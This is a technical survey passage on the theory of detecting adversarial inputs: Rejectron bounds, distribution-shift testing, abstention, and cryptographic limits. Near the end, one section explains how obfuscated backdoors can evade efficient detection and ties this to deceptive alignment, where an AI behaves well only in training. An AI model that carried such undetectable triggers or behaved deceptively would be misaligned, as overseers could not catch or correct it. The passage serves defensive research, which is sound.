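At δ = 1%, the bound has these values:

| Class of rules | VC dimension | Training examples, and as many test inputs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 10,000 | 7.6% |
| Intervals | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Half-spaces for images of CIFAR-10 size | 3,073 | 1,000,000 | 36% |
| Half-spaces for images of CIFAR-10 size | 3,073 | 66,000,000 | 5% |

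Neural networks typically have far higher VC dimensions than half-spaces, so the bound is useless for neural networks at realistic sample sizes. A designer can trade mistakes for false positives by changing ε. For intervals with 10,000 examples, reducing the limit on mistakes to 1% raises the bound on false positives to 57%.

No learner can do much better in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class for which the expected error rate and false-positive rate add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled test inputs the learner has. In ordinary learning, where the test inputs also come from P, the error falls roughly as d/n.

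An invented example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose P gives each of 200 rare inputs a probability of 1 in 10,000, Q picks evenly among them, and four of them have an exceptional label. After 10,000 training examples, about 74 of the 200 are still unseen, including 1.5 of the exceptions on average. Rejecting all 74 loses 0.74% of normal inputs. Giving them all the usual label produces an average error rate of 0.74% under Q. With four times as many training examples, an opponent can choose 400 rarer inputs, and both figures fall only by half.

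Rejectron only limits the share of mistakes. A bound of 7.6% on a batch of 10,000 inputs allows more than 700 mistakes, so it offers no protection against a searcher who needs only one accepted anomaly. The bound is useful when harm grows with the number of mistakes, as with spam. The designer also has to wait for a batch of test inputs, although Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a detector of offensive images could run once a day and remove images after the fact.

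One experiment used a test set of handwritten letters. Half were normal, and the other half were 3,000 nearly identical copies of each of eight letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns what to reject without using the test inputs, had an error rate of 77%. A simplified version of Rejectron, which trains a network to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejects the ones that clearly belong to the test set, had a low error rate and few false positives. But 24,000 near-copies of eight pictures are easy to recognize, and a determined opponent would vary them more.

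### Computing time

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset, even when no rule fits it perfectly. This is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that an easier task is enough. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by the classifier's label. Within each part, it searches for rules that flag many test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it rejects whatever these rules flag.

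Finding such rules is called reliable learning, because the rules must almost never make one of the two kinds of error. Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, so a class with no efficient reliable learner has no efficient method of this kind either. There is an efficient method for the odd-or-even rules from the earlier example. Conjunctions, such as "contains a link and comes from a new account", are easy to learn from ordinary examples, but there is probably no efficient method of this kind for them. Such a method could also be used to learn DNFs, which join several conjunctions with "or", and whether DNFs can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

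Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the entire test set instead of individual inputs. If it accepts the set, its error on the test distribution must be low. If the test and training distributions are the same, it must accept with high probability. They give efficient algorithms for several classes of functions when the training data follow a known distribution such as a bell curve.

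Their algorithm for half-spaces still works when checking for disagreement alone fails. If the boundary passes near the middle of the training data, the learner can locate it precisely, then check that few test inputs fall where the remaining candidates disagree. But if the boundary is 10 standard deviations out, training examples almost never fall beyond it, and the disagreement method needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. The learner then compares the moments of the test inputs, such as averages of squares and fourth powers, with those of the training distribution. If the average square is about 1 in every direction, at most about 1% of test inputs can lie 10 or more units away in any one direction. If the average fourth power is also about 3, as for a bell curve, the limit falls to about 0.03%. The learner can therefore give every test input the common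 label without knowing where the boundary is.

Rejecting whole test sets does not make the problem easier when the training distribution is arbitrary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient learner that rejects whole sets can be turned into one that rejects single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has distinguished it from the training data. The conversion turns this into a weak test for single inputs and combines many such tests into a strong one. The obstacle about DNFs therefore also applies to half-spaces in this setting. It disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before seeing the test set.

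Progress has been faster when the training distribution is known and well behaved. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that rejects individual inputs. For DNFs with s conjunctions over d uniformly distributed bits, the method reduces the running time from about d^√s to d^(O(log² s)). It looks for a polynomial whose average over the test inputs with a given predicted label is much higher than over the training inputs with that label. It then rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest, and repeats.

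### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Some systems have to answer each input before the next one arrives. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of honest inputs from P into which an opponent inserts any number of others. Mistakes count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on honest ones. The learner never finds out which inputs were honest, though in the basic version it sees every correct label afterwards.

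If the designer knows P, the guarantee is very strong. For any β above 0, the learner makes at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

mistakes in T rounds, and on average it abstains on at most 2T/β honest inputs. For intervals and a million rounds, setting β = T gives at most 96 mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions on honest inputs, even against an opponent who adapts to everything the learner has done.

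The learner tracks a number that measures how much the remaining rules could still disagree about fresh honest inputs. For each new input, it computes what the number would become under each label. It abstains if both results would be large, and otherwise predicts the label with the larger result. A mistake then cuts the number by at least a quarter. The number starts below (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make.

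If the designer doesn't know P, the best possible balance is about √(dT) mistakes and as many abstentions on honest inputs, or roughly 1,400 of each in the same example, ignoring constants. This result assumes that the opponent fixes all the inserted inputs in advance, so it doesn't cover a search that learns from the detector's answers. For adaptive opponents, the guarantees cover only certain classes. The bound for linear rules in p dimensions includes the term p⁵ · log⁵ T, and at p = 20 the factor p⁵ alone is 3.2 million, more than the number of rounds.

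### When the correct rule is outside the class

All of these guarantees assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class, or nearly does. Suppose the threshold rule has one exception, which is that numbers between 100 and 101 are negative. The learner labels 100.5 as positive instead of abstaining, and an opponent who knows about the exception can send that number every time. Training data with no examples from that region would not reveal the exception.

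The designer could enlarge the class to include every threshold with one exceptional interval. A learner that allows no mistakes would then have to abstain on nearly everything it hasn't seen, because any unseen positive number might be in the exception. But Rejectron's bound grows only by a factor of about 1.7, because the larger class has a VC dimension of 3 instead of 1. A designer who is unsure of the class therefore has good reason to accept a small share of mistakes.

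Rejectron's guarantees weaken sharply, though, if even the best rule in the class makes a few errors. Suppose that rule mislabels a share η of both training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, every learner's expected error rate and false-positive rate add up to at least √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%. At that η, even with unlimited data, Rejectron guarantees only that errors are at most 30% and false positives at most 57%. The method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues guarantees at most about 11% errors at a false-positive rate of 20%, but it requires a known training distribution and a suitable class.

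The correct rule must also stay the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of detecting illegal images, where a change in the law would change the labels. Extra training examples from an opponent do no harm if their labels are correct, because they only rule out wrong candidate rules, but a wrong label can rule out the correct one. If the true threshold is 4.5 and someone labels 4 as positive, the learner mislabels everything from 4 up to 4.5 without abstaining. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) constructs a learner for thresholds that tolerates randomly flipped labels while an opponent inserts inputs, if the designer knows P.

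### Forcing the learner to abstain

Some opponents only want the learner to abstain. The injection model doesn't count this as harm, since it doesn't penalize abstaining on an inserted input. That suits one of its motivating examples, a processor that predicts which branch a program will take and can wait when the prediction is uncertain. The model is less suitable for a system that has to act. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies systems that imitate an expert and hand control back when conditions change, so an opponent could keep the expert permanently busy by triggering these handovers.

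In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assign a fixed loss to each abstention. Their guarantee is the ordinary bound on losses plus this fixed loss multiplied by the share of adversarial inputs. If a human review costs £2 and an opponent sends 1,000 of 10,000 messages, the extra term is £0.20 per message, or £2,000 in total. This may be affordable, but if the reviewers can handle only 500 messages a day, honest messages will wait in the same queue.

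An opponent can also make the learner reject honest inputs. In the interval example, the learner rejects every input in a gap that holds 20 test inputs, including the honest ones. An opponent with 1,000 inputs can put 20 in each of the 50 widest gaps, which contain about 20% of the honest inputs if those are spread evenly. With 10,000 training examples, the gaps are narrower and the same attack affects only about 3% of honest inputs. Rejectron's bound on false positives covers such attacks, which is one reason Rejectron needs so many examples.

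Learners that accept or reject a whole test set are the easiest to disrupt. Among 10,000 inputs from a standard bell curve, a single value of 1,000 raises the average square from 1 to about 101, so a learner that compares moments such as this one rejects the whole set. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a tolerant learner that must accept whenever the training and test distributions are close in total variation distance. An opponent who contributes one input in 10,000 can change that distance by at most 0.0001.

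## Limits when both sides have bounded computation

The total variation bound allows the detector to compute any test, and the geometric results show that accepted anomalies exist, but not that anyone can find them. Real detectors and searchers have limited computing time, which can hurt either side. Cryptography provides clear examples of both cases.

### Anomalies that no efficient test detects

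A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Suppose normal data are random million-bit strings, and anomalies are million-bit strings produced by a generator with a 128-bit seed. The generator has at most 2^128 outputs, which is at most a 2^−999,872 fraction of all million-bit strings. A detector that tries every seed and rejects any string the generator can produce catches every anomaly and practically never rejects a normal input. The total variation distance between the two distributions is almost exactly 1.

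Trying every seed at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years. A detector that stops after 2^40 seeds, about a trillion, catches three in every 10^27 anomalies. Better tests may exist, but if the generator is secure, no feasible test has power noticeably above its false-positive rate, so every feasible score has an AUC of practically 0.5.

With unlimited computation, a large enough batch exposes any source that differs from P, but batches don't help a detector with bounded computation against a secure generator. Suppose a test could tell 100 generator outputs from 100 random strings, with power exceeding its false-positive rate by δ. To judge a single string, the designer could put it at a random position among 100, fill the earlier positions with generator outputs and the later ones with random strings, and run the test. On average, this single-string test would have an advantage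 of δ/100. A secure generator makes that advantage negligible, so δ is negligible too.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist because decades of attempts to invert the standard candidates have failed.

### A test that includes every other test

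A designer who has never heard of this generator might still catch its outputs by running all possible tests at once. Each test is a program that lists the strings it rejects, and a test whose program has k bits is allotted a fraction 2^−k of the total allowed false-positive rate. If no program is the beginning of another, these fractions add up to at most 1, so the combined test stays within the allowed rate. The combined test is a version of the universal test that the logician Per Martin-Löf introduced in 1966.

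Suppose the total false-alarm budget is one in a million and a program of 5,000 bits can list the generator's outputs. The universal test lets that program reject about 2^−5,020 of all strings. The generator's outputs make up only 2^−999,872 of all strings, so the test rejects every one of them. It also rejects every string in any other target set that a program can list and that is rare enough under P. A source that keeps sending one string with no shorter description can still pass, as the theorems about undetectable sources imply.

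But no program can compute the universal test. A string that no test has listed yet might appear on a list later, so the designer never knows when to accept it. If a program could decide whether a string passes, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first million-bit string that does. That longer program would be a very short description of the string, and one of the combined tests rejects strings that have descriptions much shorter than themselves. The string would therefore fail, which is a contradiction. Stopping each test after a fixed time makes the combination computable but loses the slow tests, including the one that tries 2^128 seeds.

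### Accepted anomalies that no efficient search finds

Digital signatures use the same kind of hardness to constrain the searcher. The holder of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard guarantee that an attacker with limited computing power who knows the public key cannot sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on others. Such schemes also exist if one-way functions do.

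Suppose every genuine payment order to a bank carries a valid 512-bit signature, and the detector rejects all other orders, so its false-positive rate is zero. The detector would still accept some anomalies, because at least one of the roughly 10^154 possible signatures for a fraudulent order is valid. If the search could reach any input, the detector's worst-case power would be 0%, but no feasible search finds a valid signature. A copy of the detector doesn't help, since it contains only the public key. Queries don't help either, because the detector rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects a random one.

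This detector checks who signed an input, not whether the input is normal. It accepts a fraudulent order signed by a dishonest employee, and it accepts anything signed with a leaked private key. Most natural data also have no signer. A camera over a packing line could sign its photographs, but it would sign photographs of broken tablets too. The signatures would protect the photographs from tampering on the way to the detector, but the detector would still have to recognize broken tablets.

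### From signatures to a learning problem

Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to show that a classifier can withstand every efficient search for adversarial examples even though a search with unlimited computation would succeed. They start from any classification task whose classifier does well on unaltered inputs but can be fooled by changing only a few coordinates. For example, it might mislabel 5% of unaltered inputs, while small changes can fool it on 90%.

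In the new task, each input comes with a short signature and keeps its old label. The new classifier rejects an input whose signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. A searcher who changes only the signature gains nothing, because the rest of the input and its label stay the same, and changing anything else requires forging a signature. An efficient searcher therefore still succeeds on about 5% of inputs, while an unlimited one can pick an adversarial example, find a valid signature for it by trying every possible one, and succeed on about 90%. The signature has to be short so that replacing it doesn't use up the permitted changes.

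A learner normally sees only examples, so the public key has to come with them. Garg and colleagues generate a new key pair for each example and attach the public key, encoded with an error-correcting code so that the permitted changes can't turn it into a different key.

This protection works only if the searcher must stay within the permitted distance. Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a searcher who may send any input can sign whatever they like with keys of their own. The bank's detector avoids this because it has one fixed public key, but the bank had to get that key from a source other than the data.

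The result also holds without rejection. Garg and colleagues construct a two-label task and a classifier that never rejects inputs, where efficient attackers almost never succeed and unlimited ones succeed about half the time. They also prove a converse. If a program can efficiently sample the inputs, and unlimited attackers do noticeably better than efficient ones, then a program can efficiently produce logical formulas that nearly always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. This kind of protection therefore requires a task that contains a hard problem.

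Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help robust learning in a practical task such as image classification. They accept that their construction may look ad hoc, but argue that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help at all. Adaptive evaluations give little reason to expect it to help with images, since gradient searches found errors in most of the detectors they were designed to attack, and did so in feasible time.

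### Detecting a randomly chosen trigger

An attacker who can modify a model doesn't have to search for an input it gets wrong. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define the task of recognizing the trigger as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class. Every function in the class labels each input 0 or 1.
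2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must label x* differently from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to tell which.

A novelty score that looks only at the input has an AUC of 0.5 in this setting, because the trigger is a random draw from normal data. The defender receives the function's full description and has to examine the function as well as the input.

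It matters that the attacker chooses f before learning the trigger. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose the f that outputs 1 on it, then replace f with a function that outputs 1 on a different, random input. The defender would see a function whose single 1 is in a random place and a random input on which it outputs 0, which is almost always what the defender would see with an honest function too.

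Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class, until it reaches ½, the same as guessing. The defender fails, for example, when the class can label 20 equally common inputs in every possible way and f's labels are random. The attacker flips the trigger's label, which gives another random labelling, so the defender learns nothing. Here d is 20 and ε is 1/20.

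When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use the suspect function as a source of training data. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function, and trains a learner on them to predict the label of the suspect input. The chance that any of these examples has an altered label is at most 1/5. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the label the function gives it.

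Suppose f outputs 0 everywhere, and the attacker adds a tiny interval of 1s around the trigger that covers one input in 10,000. About 82% of the time, a learner given 2,000 examples gets only 0s and predicts 0 for the trigger, where f* outputs 1. For intervals, d is 2, and the proof limits the defender's chance of losing to about 3d/2,000, or 0.3%. For half-spaces over images of CIFAR-10 size, d is 3,073, and the same bound guarantees the defender a 95% chance of winning only if ε is below about one in 920,000.

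The learner in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learner, the defender can use that instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient detection. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false, using a class of random functions. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* and detection is trivial. However, no efficient learner can predict the functions' outputs. In a less trivial version, each function may have one exceptional input written into its description. The attacker can now insert a trigger, and the defender can find it by reading the description.

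The proof assumes that all programs can consult the same random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions are enough to construct a class that has efficient detection but no efficient learner without this assumption. They know of no natural example of such a class.

Decision trees are a natural class where detection is faster than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. A leaf at depth k receives a 2^−k share of uniformly random inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.05% of them reach a leaf deeper than 20. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree f and depth k* in the backdoored tree f*. Because the trees disagree on the trigger, they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a 2^−(k+k*) share of inputs. If ε,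 the limit on how often they disagree, is below 2^−40 (about one in a trillion), k and k* must add up to more than 40. Since k is almost never above 20 for a random trigger, k* almost always is. The defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if its leaf is deeper than 20.

For general programs, detection can be infeasible. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. Suppose f uses a secret key to compute a pseudorandom bit for each input. The attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which works on every input except the trigger and gives no usable information about the bit there. The attacker then hard-codes the opposite bit for the trigger and obfuscates the program. If one-way functions and efficient obfuscators exist, no efficient defender does noticeably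 better than guessing. With 128-bit inputs and programs of a million bits, dε is below 10^−32, so a defender with unlimited computing would almost certainly win.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing makes the trigger random in deceptive alignment. For the same reason, their guarantee doesn't cover a directed search, where the searcher chooses the input. They think methods like the depth check may carry over to deceptive alignment better than methods based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour.

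### Flagging an input or answering it again

A defender who suspects an input can flag it or spend more computing time on a better answer. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares these options when the attacker may send any input and both sides have limited computing power. In detection, the defender publishes a model and sets a rule for flagging inputs before the attack. Detection succeeds if the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or if the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from normal ones. In mitigation, which Gluch and colleagues call active defence, the defender can also compute new answers after seeing the inputs.

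For classification, mitigation has no fundamental advantage over detection. Suppose a mitigating defender labels 98% of the attacker's inputs correctly and the published model labels only 60% correctly, so they disagree on at least 38% of these inputs. If each is right on 99% of normal inputs, they disagree on at most 2% of those. A detector can therefore relabel each input using the mitigating defender's method and flag it if the published model's label differs. This takes about as much computation as the defender's training and answering combined. The reverse conversion, Tramèr's construction of a classifier from a detector, may require an infeasible search.

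Some classification tasks allow neither defence. Suppose each normal input contains a public key, a visible bit and a copy of that bit encrypted with the key, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A learner can label every normal input correctly by copying the visible bit. The attacker encrypts one random bit and shows another. The two bits always match in normal data but only half the time in the attack, so the total variation distance is 0.5. Without the private key, no efficient defender can tell whether the bits match, so the defender can't flag the attack or label its inputs better than chance. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that prompt filters and output filters for language models both face significant computational barriers under standard cryptographic assumptions.

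Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools every defender below a certain size or a defence, provided the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing power. They treat the contest as a zero-sum game between small programs. One side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few of these programs, so a larger program can carry it out. If each small program has fewer than about a million logic gates, the winner needs on the order of 10^12 gates.

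When an input can have many valid answers, as in generative tasks, mitigation can succeed where detection fails. Gluch and colleagues construct a task around a long computation that parallel processing cannot speed up much. Each input contains a state of this computation and a proof that the state is ℓ steps from the start. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides ℓ.

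Suppose the defender has enough compute for 10^12 steps of training. The attacker gives the published model an early state, then feeds each answer back in as the next input. If every answer were valid, about two million rounds would reach step 10^12. Ignoring constants, the model cannot keep giving valid answers much beyond that step, because nobody has had time to compute those later states. The attacker finds the first input on which the model fails and sends an encrypted version, which looks like any other encrypted input.

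A mitigating defender can continue the computation from the state in that input. This takes only about a million more steps, which the defender can run on the encrypted data without decrypting it. A detector could run the same steps, but comparing the result with the model's answer would not reveal an attack, because two valid answers can differ. In a second version of the task, the defender needs fresh examples instead of extra computation. Drawing about √K new examples after the attack is enough for the defender to succeed where a model trained on K examples fails.

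This separation rests on strong cryptographic assumptions, while the conversion for classification needs no cryptography. The separation requires computations that resist parallel speed-up, proofs that can be updated at each step of a computation, and identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data. The version with fresh examples replaces the first two requirements with digital signatures and short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true.

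Evidence from practical systems is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others, in which defences that did extra computing on each input were no more robust than fixed models under adaptive attack. They also cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and others, in which language models given more time to reason resisted many kinds of attack better, with some exceptions. The defender in Gluch and colleagues' proof runs a separate computation and never consults the trained model again, so the theorem does not directly explain that improvement.
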